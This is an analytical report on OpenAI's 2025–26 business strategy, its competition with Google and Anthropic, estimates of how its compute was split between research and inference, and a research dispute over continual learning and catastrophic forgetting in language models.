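On Monday 1 December 2025, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" and moving resources into ChatGPT. Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier and added it to its search engine the same day. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," Altman wrote (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). The week before the memo, he had told staff to expect "rough vibes" because of Google's recovery. Anthropic was also a threat, because its Claude models were popular with businesses and had become much better at writing code.

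Altman wanted ChatGPT to adapt more to each user, generate better images, and answer faster and more reliably, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025). The request for better images seems at odds with the complaint that the DALL-E team was short of resources. Altman postponed other work to make room for what he called a "surge" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025). The Associated Press (2025) listed Pulse, a personal assistant, among the delayed projects, along with advertising and agents to help users with shopping and health.

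Everything on that list is a product, so the reported order moved effort from OpenAI's future products to its current one. That makes it weaker evidence of a retreat from research than its fame suggests, although Altman may also have cut research without anyone leaking it, and a surge uses chips as well as people. The delay to advertising was also short. OpenAI announced that by the end of March 2026 an advertising pilot was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $100 million.

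OpenAI had already declared a code orange over ChatGPT's quality before the code red, Search Engine Land reported. The company's urgency scale ran from yellow through orange to red. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, played down the December order at a conference eight days after the memo. In Fortune (2025), he calls the order "a way of forcing company focus" at a company that was "doing a bazillion things".

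### How a chatbot might hold on to its users

Xiao, the investor and former OpenAI researcher, thinks that whether OpenAI has the best model is the wrong question. She told the Financial Times that the company was converting its technical lead into "platform lock-in", where leaving a product is difficult or expensive enough that users stay even if a competitor is equally good or slightly better.

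Habit discourages people from switching chatbots, since someone who has asked ChatGPT questions for two years opens it without comparing the alternatives. ChatGPT can also remember a user's earlier conversations and preferences, and *OpenAI has started to form a "moat"*, from the investment newsletter UncoverAlpha, argued that moving to a competitor becomes more of a nuisance as this history grows. A user who has connected ChatGPT to an email account, a calendar and files at work has to set up those connections again elsewhere. OpenAI also expects people who are used to ChatGPT at home to want it at work, which would turn its consumer lead into business sales.

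In his February 2026 essay *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Evans doubted that these switching costs amount to much. He distinguished them from a network effect, in which a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Developers had to write software for Windows because it had nearly all the users, and people had to buy Windows because it had nearly all the software. ChatGPT's memory makes it inconvenient for a user to leave, but it doesn't make the product more useful to anyone else.

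Memory also gives only heavy users a reason to stay. Evans pointed out that 80% of ChatGPT's users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day, and that only 5% paid. Google and Meta could offer their own chatbots through products people already used.

Siegel, whom Fortune (2025) interviewed about OpenAI's strategy that August, described lock-in favourably but with a condition, saying that a user whose habits ChatGPT has learned has no reason to leave "as long as it's competitive". This implies that people stay until a competitor's advantage outweighs the trouble of switching. If switching is easy, OpenAI can't let its models fall far behind without losing users.

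Xiao's argument also conflicts with the argument about a cut-throat race. If habit keeps users loyal, OpenAI can survive a few months with the second-best model and could use some of its chips for riskier research in the meantime. The former employees assumed that customers would follow the best model. Xiao and the former employees could both be right if consumers tend to stay and businesses are more willing to switch, which is the explanation that best fits events in 2026.

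### Consumers mostly stayed

| | ChatGPT, weekly users | Gemini app, monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 800 million | 650 million |
| Autumn 2026 | 1.2 billion | 1 billion |
| Growth | 50% | 54% |

The ChatGPT figure for 2026 comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published on 29 September 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced the Gemini figure on 28 October, as PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*.

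The table counts ChatGPT's users weekly and Gemini's monthly. Someone who opens an app once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about one weekly count in four. Gemini's weekly total must therefore be below 1 billion, perhaps far below, and ChatGPT's lead is larger than it appears in the table. The growth rates are nearly the same, and they are safer to compare because each company is measured against its own earlier figure.

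ChatGPT's user base did not collapse after Google's recovery, or after a political controversy. *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some consumers boycotted the chatbot in March 2026 over OpenAI's agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. The total number of users still kept rising. This is consistent with lock-in but doesn't establish it, because new users can offset those who leave, and many people may use both apps. A better test would follow a group of users for a year and count how many stopped using ChatGPT after trying a competitor.

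Growth was also slower than OpenAI had planned. On 28 July The Information reported that ChatGPT was close to 1 billion weekly users, a number the company had meant to reach seven months earlier. The share of users who paid did rise, though. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg, puts the number of paying users at over 100 million in early December, or about 8% of the total. In February OpenAI had counted 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users, which together made up between 6% and 7%.

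### Businesses were readier to switch

A company that builds software on a language model can often send the same requests to another supplier's model instead, and Evans noted that the company's customers neither know nor care which one it uses. Habit and stored history matter much less for such companies.

OpenAI missed several monthly revenue targets in early 2026 after losing ground to Anthropic among programmers and businesses, the Wall Street Journal's Berber Jin reported in an article reposted by Low (2026). Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told colleagues she was worried the company might not be able to pay for its future computing contracts. One estimate in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pivots to coding and enterprise as market share declines* (2026) put Anthropic's share of the business market at 40% and OpenAI's at 27%.

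By the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was 1,127% higher than a year earlier, while OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown 77% to $50 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Citing Anthropic's securities filing, Fortune reported that Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualised.

The totals are not directly comparable. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic records the full value of sales through cloud companies such as Amazon as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense, while OpenAI records only the part it keeps of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft. If a customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $20, Anthropic would report $100 of revenue and OpenAI would report $80. This could account for much of the difference between $68 billion and $50 billion, but it can hardly explain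 why one company's revenue grew twelvefold while the other's did not double.

### The end of "ChatGPT first"

In response, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told a company-wide meeting in March 2026 that the company would concentrate on coding tools and business customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026) quotes her remarks, which the Wall Street Journal obtained: "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." She called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call" and said OpenAI was behaving as if it were under a code red. Altman and Chen were reviewing which projects to cut, six weeks after Chen had told the Financial Times in February that long-term research took most of the company's compute.

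Current and former employees told the Journal that OpenAI had been running too many projects at once and often moved compute between teams at short notice. Built In's *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’* lists nine side projects, most of them products, including a web browser, consumer devices, a jobs platform, a robotics programme and the video app Sora, which OpenAI closed that month. Like the code red, the policy was mainly a choice between ways of earning money, although the same chips could have gone to research.

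Codex, an agent that writes and runs software, gained the most. It had 1.6 million users in early March. By late September, Codex and ChatGPT Work, a related product for office work, together had more than 35 million weekly users, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Businesses supplied a little over 40% of OpenAI's revenue in March and more than half by November.

"ChatGPT first" fairly describes OpenAI's policy in the winter of 2025–26, but not in the year that followed. The change in policy made little difference to the critics' main complaint. ChatGPT and Codex run on the same family of language models, so a researcher who wanted to build something else was no better off after the change.

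Brockman gave the fullest public defence of the new policy in an April interview with Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said that OpenAI's top two applications were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and that the company did not have enough compute even for those. He also conceded that, although OpenAI's models had excelled in programming competitions, the company had done too little to prepare them for the messy code that real businesses have, and had taken this seriously only from about the middle of 2025. Anthropic had therefore gained ground partly by making its models more usable, and more blue-sky research at OpenAI would not have made OpenAI's own models more usable.

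Evans was less impressed. In his newsletter of 22 March 2026, he wrote that the side quests had been experiments in finding "something more durable than a commodity model" (Evans, 2026). By dropping them, OpenAI saved compute but gave up several chances of finding an advantage that competitors couldn't copy.

### What investors were willing to pay

Investors kept buying OpenAI shares as the company concentrated on ChatGPT. On 31 March it closed a $122 billion funding round that valued it at $852 billion, up from $500 billion. It filed confidentially in June to go public and expects to list in 2027. In early November it reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

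These prices are a poor test of the strategy. The March round closed during what Brockman later called a very hard half-year, when the company was missing its own targets. Investors were also paying for expected growth across the whole industry, and nobody knows what they would have paid if OpenAI had kept more exploratory projects.

Growth began to accelerate after OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, according to Deutscher. Brockman also credited the coding tools and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's large user base had not prevented the slowdown. The company needed a better model, which came from research, and better products.

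This supports the reply that a lead in users lasts only while the models stay competitive, but it doesn't show which research OpenAI should have funded. GPT-5.6 Sol came out of the main language-model programme, which executives had protected. The commercial case for concentration is strong over a year or two.

The commercial case is weaker over a longer period. Evans wrote that about half a dozen companies had models of roughly equal ability in early 2026, and that he knew of no mechanism that would give one of them a lasting lead. He thought the most obvious breakthrough that could create one was continual learning. If a model could keep learning from the people who used it, each new user might improve it for the others, and ChatGPT would have the network effect it lacks. Tworek had failed to get the resources he wanted for research on continual learning. Evans added that nobody could plan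 on such a breakthrough, and an executive with contracts to pay for might reasonably have refused to bet much on it. When Kantrowitz asked Brockman whether OpenAI might miss something by betting so heavily on text models, Brockman answered, "absolutely, yes."

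## How much of OpenAI's compute goes to research

Chen claimed that long-term research takes the "majority" of OpenAI's compute but gave no number. Outsiders have estimated the split between inference and R&D from leaked investor documents, OpenAI's disclosures about its electrical power, and audited accounts that reached a journalist. R&D here covers all experiments, data generation and training, whether or not a product results. Most of these estimates put R&D at half of OpenAI's compute or more in both 2024 and 2025. They don't show how much of that R&D was exploratory, which is what the critics care about.

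### The estimate for 2024

The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the computing power and finances of AI companies. It estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion (roughly 71%) going to R&D and $2 billion to inference. OpenAI rented nearly all its chips from cloud companies that year, so its cloud bill is a fair measure of the compute it had.

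Epoch started from press reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts, so the $1 billion was only part of what it spent in 2024. Epoch assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure. It then added research to training, because nobody outside the company knows how OpenAI distinguishes them. The choice of schedule makes little difference to the result. R&D would have been 69% of the total with no spreading and 77% with a three-year schedule.

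Epoch also estimated how much of the $5 billion went on final training runs. It looked at models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. For GPT-4.5, the largest item, it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
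| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Price per chip per hour | $1.50 | $3 |

Values in the middle of these ranges (about 63,000 chips for 122 days at $2.12 per chip-hour) give a cost of about $390 million. For the other models, Epoch estimated the number of arithmetic operations in training and converted it into a cost, using standard assumptions about how efficiently the chips ran. The final runs together cost about $500 million, or a tenth of R&D compute spending.

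The estimate has several weaknesses, most of which Epoch pointed out itself. The financial documents dated from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. The range for GPT-4.5 is very wide, but even if every high estimate were right, that run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the R&D total. The figures probably leave out the compute that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch thought this was likely to be less than the compute OpenAI used for its own inference. If the two were equal, the R&D share would fall to 58%. Leaving out Microsoft's compute makes sense, however, because OpenAI could not have moved Microsoft's chips to research.

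Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese AI companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI. They warned that these are shares of spending, not of computation. Chips sit idle between experiments and after failed jobs, while engineers keep them busy during a final run, so a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation. Final runs would therefore take more than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute if it were measured in operations.

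### Half of a much larger total in 2025

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reported that OpenAI had split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. The announcement gives no exact percentages, but other Epoch figures are consistent with it. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* (2026) estimated inference spending from August to December 2025 at $4 billion, assuming it rose in line with revenue. OpenAI earned $6 billion of its roughly $13 billion in 2025 revenue during those months, which implies nearly $9 billion in inference spending for the full year. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute that year, so inference would have accounted for a little over half.

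A smaller share of a fast-growing total can still be a large increase. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates these by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, so a chip 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3 H100s. OpenAI had disclosed that its data centres had a power capacity of 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch converted this into chips using Nvidia's sales mix and the power each type of server draws.

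The following table applies the two R&D shares to Epoch's capacity estimates.

| H100-equivalents | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5 times |
| R&D (71%, then 50%) | 274,000 | 872,000 | 3.2 times |
| Inference (29%, then 50%) | 112,000 | 872,000 | 7.8 times |

OpenAI thus had roughly three times as much compute for R&D, even though R&D's share fell by about 21 percentage points. The amount would have shrunk only if the share had fallen below 16%.

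The calculation is approximate because it applies each year's average division of spending to year-end capacity, and OpenAI may have divided its chips differently in December than in March. The capacity figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million for the end of 2025. It also describes a second method, which starts from cloud spending instead of power and gives 506,000 for 2024 and 1.64 million for 2025. With those totals, R&D compute grew 2.3-fold. Spending on it rose less, from about $5 billion to $8 billion, partly because newer chips do more work per dollar and partly because year-end capacity is well above the year's average when growth is rapid.

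Either side of the dispute could use these numbers. OpenAI's researchers had at least twice as much compute in total as a year earlier, so it is hard to argue that the company was retreating from R&D. But 56% of the 1.36 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI added in 2025 went to inference, so users gained more than researchers did. Researchers could also have had more requests refused even as their total compute grew, because a convincing experiment needs more compute as the main models grow.

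### The audited accounts

In June 2026 the independent journalist Ed Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. According to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), the Financial Times had verified the documents, and its own report cited people familiar with the matter who confirmed the numbers.

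| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 |

R&D's share of OpenAI's costs fell from 63% in 2024 to 56% in 2025. Sales and marketing grew fastest, to more than five times its 2024 level. Chen had said that long-term research received the majority of OpenAI's "compute and investment". The accounts support his claim about investment if he meant spending and if all R&D counts as long-term research.

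The accounts put revenue for 2025 at $13.07 billion. Sen's figure of more than $20 billion, in the Benzinga summary of the February article, was probably an annualised rate. TechSpot noted that monthly revenue was approaching $2 billion by the end of the year.

Garfinkle (2026), in a Fortune newsletter, *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, reserved judgment on the leaked accounts because she had not seen them herself and expected a share listing to produce final versions. The Financial Times's check makes a forgery unlikely, but it doesn't show what OpenAI included in each line.

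The payments to Microsoft are easier to compare with Epoch's compute shares than the totals are. In 2025 OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion of these payments as R&D and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing what it sells. Zitron believed the R&D payments were mostly for training models, and TechSpot believed cost of revenue mainly reflected inference. If both are right, about 64% of this spending went to R&D, well above Epoch's half.

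Accounting lines and compute shares measure different things, for several reasons:

- R&D expenses include researchers' pay. A comment under *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discussed OpenAI's 2025 projections as The Information had reported them. Besides R&D compute, they implied about $40 billion of other research spending in 2030, apparently mostly pay.
- Cost of revenue can include charges that buy no compute. Microsoft was entitled to a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, for example. If OpenAI recorded those payments there, it spent less than $6.05 billion on inference at Microsoft and the R&D share was higher than 64%.
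- Companies have some choice about where to record the cost of serving people who don't pay. OpenAI also paid Microsoft $527 million under sales and marketing, and some of that may have been inference for free users of ChatGPT.
- OpenAI rented chips from other suppliers too, including Oracle and CoreWeave, and may have used them for a different mix of work.

An earlier leak suggests a smaller share for R&D. In *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, Zitron reported from other documents that OpenAI had spent $3.76 billion on inference at Microsoft in 2024 and $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Combined with Epoch's $5 billion of R&D, the 2024 figure would still leave R&D with 57%. The 2025 figure is much harder to reconcile with Chen's claim. If OpenAI spent as much in the last quarter as in the third, its inference bill for the year was about $12.3 billion. That is more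 than 70% of everything it paid Microsoft, which would leave less than 30% for R&D.

This conflicts with the audited accounts, in which the cost of revenue paid to Microsoft for all of 2025 is lower than the leaked inference bill for nine months of that year. The leaked bill may have included inference done for research. Laboratories run models to produce synthetic data, and Denain and Wu described reinforcement learning as inference-heavy because the model has to generate many attempts at each problem. Part of the $8.67 billion would then be R&D compute. OpenAI may instead have recorded some of the cost of answering users as R&D, in which case the accounts overstate research and Chen's claim was wrong for 2025 under any definition. The accounts deserve more weight than the leaked bill because they are audited and cover the full year, but they don't settle which explanation is right.

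### R&D includes the next ChatGPT model

Even an exact figure for R&D compute would not resolve the dispute. Before a final training run, a laboratory runs smaller experiments, which Epoch calls derisking runs, to find out which data, settings and methods will work at full scale. It also uses small runs to predict the results of large ones, generates synthetic training data, and trains models that it never releases. All of this counts as R&D compute, and much of it prepares the next model for ChatGPT. Basic research is part of the same $4.5 billion that remained in 2024 after the final runs, and Epoch's method cannot separate it from the rest.

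Final runs take only a tenth of R&D, so OpenAI spends far more on finding out how to build models than on building the released versions. But the other nine-tenths did not necessarily all go to exploratory research.

The growth in total compute limits how severe any cut to exploratory research could have been. If R&D compute grew 3.2 times in 2025, exploratory research would have lost compute only if its share of R&D fell by more than two-thirds, for example from 30% to below 9%. A smaller fall would have left exploratory researchers with more chips than before, but fewer relative to their colleagues. That might still have felt like neglect, particularly if their experiments had come to need more compute. No published figure shows how exploratory research's share changed.

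### What "majority" could mean

The table compares three meanings of "long-term research". The lower figures for 2025 use Epoch's even split, and the higher ones use the payments to Microsoft. Both assume that final training runs still took a tenth of R&D, as they did in 2024.

| Meaning of "long-term research" | Share of compute, 2024 | Share of compute, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All R&D | 71% | 50% to 64% |
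| R&D without final training runs | 64% | 45% to 57% |
| Exploratory research only | Unknown, below 64% | Unknown, below 45% to 57% |

If Chen meant all R&D, the evidence supports him for 2024 and probably for 2025, although Epoch's 2025 estimate is too close to half to be conclusive. But that definition includes the final training run of the next ChatGPT model, which hardly anyone would call foundational research.

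Leaving out the final runs brings the claim closer to Chen's December comparison of exploration with training the released model. The 2024 figures strongly support that comparison, since OpenAI spent about nine times as much on exploration as on final runs. They also support the stronger claim that exploration, in this broad sense, took most of OpenAI's total compute that year. For 2025, some estimates put exploration's share above half and others put it below.

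The figures come close to contradicting the claim if he meant exploratory research in the critics' sense. With Epoch's even split, the claim could not have been true in 2025, because all R&D apart from the final runs used only 45% of compute. With the higher estimate, nearly nine-tenths of the R&D outside the final runs would have had to be exploratory. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and was preparing its successors, so it can hardly have managed with the remaining tenth or so for scaling experiments, synthetic data and everything else a release requires. The available data would look the same whether the real share of exploratory research was 5% or 25%.

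### Figures for 2026 and the unpublished prospectus

Chen was describing the present when he spoke in February 2026, so figures for early 2026 would be the most relevant, but only plans are available. OpenAI expected to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which cited The Information. Brockman later testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Dividing the 2026 training figure by Brockman's total would put training at 64% of compute spending. But the two figures come from different occasions and may define training and compute differently, and a company short of chips can move them from training to inference when demand rises.

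R&D compute has also become harder to separate from inference compute. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (2026) lists an October finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. A researcher who has an agent write and run an experiment is using inference for R&D. If OpenAI counts that compute as inference, its R&D share will look smaller than it is, and if it counts it as R&D, the share will rise as agents take over more of the work.

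A share prospectus, which a company must publish before it sells stock to the public, could provide better figures. OpenAI filed a draft confidentially in June, but it was still not public in early December. In September the company ruled out a 2026 listing, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026), and by December it expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) noted that the figures for OpenAI's losses came from journalists, while Anthropic's were in its regulatory filings.

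When the prospectus appears, it should at least include official totals for R&D and cost of revenue, and perhaps explain where OpenAI records inference for free users. It might also list R&D compute separately from pay, as MiniMax's and Z.ai's listing documents did. But those documents did not list exploratory research separately, and Denain and Wu had to estimate even the cost of the final training runs from what was known about each released model. OpenAI would have to volunteer a figure for exploratory research and define the term.

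## Jerry Tworek and the dispute over continual learning

The best-documented case of OpenAI turning down an exploratory project involved Jerry Tworek, who wanted to work on continual learning, or how a model can keep learning after training. The Financial Times listed him among the people who had left over the shift towards ChatGPT. But the details in its article point to an argument with OpenAI's chief scientist about which research would succeed, rather than a complaint about ChatGPT taking priority.

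### From futures trading to reasoning models

Tworek came to AI from finance. According to TrendForce, he spent five years in Amsterdam developing futures trading strategies, which drew him to reinforcement learning. When he joined OpenAI in 2019, it had about 30 employees. He led research on the original Codex, a programming model that became the basis of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. OpenAI's current coding agent is also called Codex. Tworek became vice-president of research in 2022, according to *OpenAI reasoning chief Jerry Tworek quits after 7 years* (Panda, 2026).

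Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026) summarises a podcast interview of 29 January 2026 in which Tworek recalled that the reasoning model o1 was "kind of cool with puzzles" but had little practical use. Customers found real uses for reasoning models only with o3 and its ability to use tools. Tworek said OpenAI "really passed the exam" by committing to reasoning before that market existed.

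OpenAI had once backed him on research with no obvious product, so a general hostility to research is an unlikely reason for the later refusal. Tworek's views had also changed. He had expected scaling up reinforcement learning to lead directly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as people across most intellectual work. By January 2026, The Decoder reported, he thought the method wasn't enough and that continual learning was one of the last important missing pieces.

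### Two accounts of the dispute

People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders had rejected his appeals for more compute and staff, and that a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki followed. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's specific scientific approach. The Irish Times reported that Pachocki thought OpenAI's existing architecture around language models was more promising.

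Maxwell Zeff had reported on the exit for Wired in January. According to the news aggregator Techmeme's summary of his article, *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*, sources said that Tworek was leaving after OpenAI sided with Pachocki in a dispute over research direction.

The two accounts are compatible, because a company that sides with its chief scientist against a proposal will usually also deny it compute. They differ in emphasis. Tworek's friends talked about resources, which makes him look like a scientist whom the company deprived of chips, while the people who described Pachocki's objection made the refusal sound like an ordinary scientific judgment. In neither account was the argument about ChatGPT's needs.

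Nobody has said publicly what Tworek proposed to build, how much compute he asked for, or exactly what Pachocki thought was wrong with the proposal, so an outsider can't judge whether the refusal was a mistake. But researchers have published a good deal about the general scientific question behind the dispute.

### Why a trained model stops learning

A model's parameters, or weights, change only during training. After training, the developer gives every user the same fixed copy. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction stays in the text of that conversation and the weights don't change, so the model can make the same mistake with the next user. A company may use old conversations to train a later model in a separate run.

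Some of the reasons for this are practical. Storing and running separate weights for each of several hundred million users would be expensive. Companies test a model before releasing it and would have to repeat those tests whenever the weights changed. If everyone shared one set of weights that learned constantly, a malicious user could teach the model something harmful.

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp fall in performance on old tasks after a model trains on new ones. A model with just two weights is enough to show how this happens. It multiplies each of its two inputs by the corresponding weight, then adds the results. Both weights start at 1.

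- **Task A** has the inputs 1 and 1, and the right answer is 2. The model computes 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, so it already knows this task.
- **Task B** has the inputs 1 and 0, and the right answer is 3. The model computes 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, which is wrong.

Training on task B alone can change only the first weight, because the second input is 0 and the second weight has no effect on the answer. The first weight rises to 3 and the model gets task B right, but its answer to task A is now 3 + 1 = 4. It has forgotten task A, even though weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks.

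Language models have billions of weights, and most of them contribute to many abilities. Training a model heavily on legal documents can therefore damage its general knowledge or reasoning.

### Ways to add a skill without losing another

*Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) lists four types of remedy: replay, regularisation, gradient-based and architecture-based methods. Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and store new information elsewhere. They can try all five approaches on the small model.

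| Method | Result in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replay: mix old tasks into the new training | Training on A and B together leads to weights of 3 and −1, which solve both | The developer must keep old data, and the amount grows |
| Regularisation: penalise changes to the weights | With a penalty equal in weight to the error on B, the first weight stops at 2, and both answers are wrong by 1 | The model learns the new task less well |
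| Gradient-based: allow only changes that leave old answers alone | The first weight rises as the second falls, so A stays at 2 and B reaches 3 | Each new task leaves less freedom for later ones |
| Architecture-based: add new weights | A third weight of 2, active only for B, raises that answer to 3 | The model grows and must recognise which task it faces |
| External memory: write the new answer down | A stored note gives 3 for the inputs 1 and 0 | The model must find the right note, and the weights are no better than before |

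Replay works perfectly here because the model has only one old task. A language model's training data covers a large part of the public internet, and a company that customises somebody else's model usually doesn't have that data. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning* avoids the need for it by having the model generate its own replay data before it learns the new task.

Tworek also worries about the stability of training. In the late January interview, he said engineers have to work hard to keep a large training run "on the rails", and that without this effort training "explodes" and produces a bad model. Models in training fairly often start producing gibberish after encountering something new, which people rarely do. A model that kept learning while millions of people used it would have to remain stable without a team of engineers repairing each failure, and replaying old data wouldn't guarantee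 stability.

He suspected that nobody had solved continual learning because the research has to be done at large scale. Only a few laboratories can afford that, and those were "busy doing other things".

### Pachocki's route through context

In Pachocki's spring 2026 podcast interview, after Tworek had left OpenAI, the interviewer mentioned that some people had left the company to work on continual learning. According to Chiang's transcript, Pachocki said he was "a little bit confused" by the movement because he thought OpenAI was already building continual learning.

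Pachocki traced the idea back to GPT-3. He said that model excited OpenAI because it could learn in context. A user could put a few examples of a task in the prompt, and the model would continue the pattern without any change to its weights. A company can do this today by giving a model its style guide and ten old reports and asking for an eleventh. Pachocki called in-context learning much more data-efficient than reinforcement learning, and said that OpenAI used reinforcement learning partly to make models better at it. He thought OpenAI had made the most progress on continual learning so far by scaling up its existing training methods, but accepted that it would take more ideas as well as more scale.

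Learning in context can't cause catastrophic forgetting, which is a great advantage over changing the weights. If the user deletes the examples, the model is exactly as it was. It is also easy to give each user or company a different context while everyone shares the same weights.

A model's context has limited space. If a model can take in 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and an office worker reads and writes 50,000 tokens a day, the context would be full after 20 working days. After that, the system has to summarise old material, discard it, or store it in files and search them when needed. Summaries lose detail, and a search finds only what the model searches for. In a standard Transformer, each new token also takes more computation to produce as the context grows. Longer contexts and better search would ease these problems without requiring a new architecture.

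The two men disagree more deeply about whether context can give a model a new skill, as opposed to new facts. Tworek complained that when a model fails it becomes "hopeless pretty quickly", even if the user pastes in the error messages. A pasted error message is new context, so this directly criticises Pachocki's route. Tworek thinks the model needs some way to change its internal knowledge after a failure. Pachocki answers that models will get better at recognising whether they are making progress. He expected that they would soon work alone for a couple of days, which would require at least some ability to recover from mistakes. Tworek was describing the models of January 2026, and his complaint may become less valid if later models get stuck less often with their weights still fixed.

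### What experiments have found

Several research groups have recently tested how much language models forget when training continues. Most compared two standard methods: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens the best of the model's own answers.

*RL's Razor* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training models on new tasks, using the same prompts for both methods, and measuring forgetting with established tests of older abilities. Because a model that barely learns the new task will also barely forget the old ones, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-off each method could reach between learning and forgetting. Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less. The gap was widest in mathematics, where supervised fine-tuning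 caused a sharp loss of older abilities even when gains on the new task were small.

They also found that forgetting depended on how far training had shifted the model's answers from the original's. This suggests why reinforcement learning does better. It can only strengthen answers the model already gives at least occasionally, so the trained model tends to stay close to the original. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards the example answer even if the model was very unlikely to produce it.

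A smaller experiment complicates that explanation. For *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, to answer scientific questions, and measured the damage to the internal circuits it used for older tasks. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the circuits, but the model learned the new task more slowly. The shift in the model's answers did not fully predict what it forgot. If the result holds for larger models, a developer who chooses reinforcement learning gets less forgetting but slower learning, which matters for a system meant to learn from a few examples. *TSRL* (2026) tries to get both benefits by adding expert demonstrations to reinforcement learning only when a trigger condition is met, and reports less forgetting than with the comparison methods.

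For the paper *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), researchers took models that turn images and instructions into robot movements and trained them on one task after another, with no special protection against forgetting. Older studies had found that this erases earlier skills, but these models forgot little when trained with reinforcement learning. Switching to supervised fine-tuning worsened results by 27 to 54 points, depending on the measure. The researchers also credited the models' size, since a large network has more room to store a new skill without disturbing an old one.

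These findings give Pachocki's side some support. When ordinary pre-trained models are trained further with a method OpenAI already uses, they keep more of their old abilities than earlier research suggested. Tworek built his career at OpenAI on the same method.

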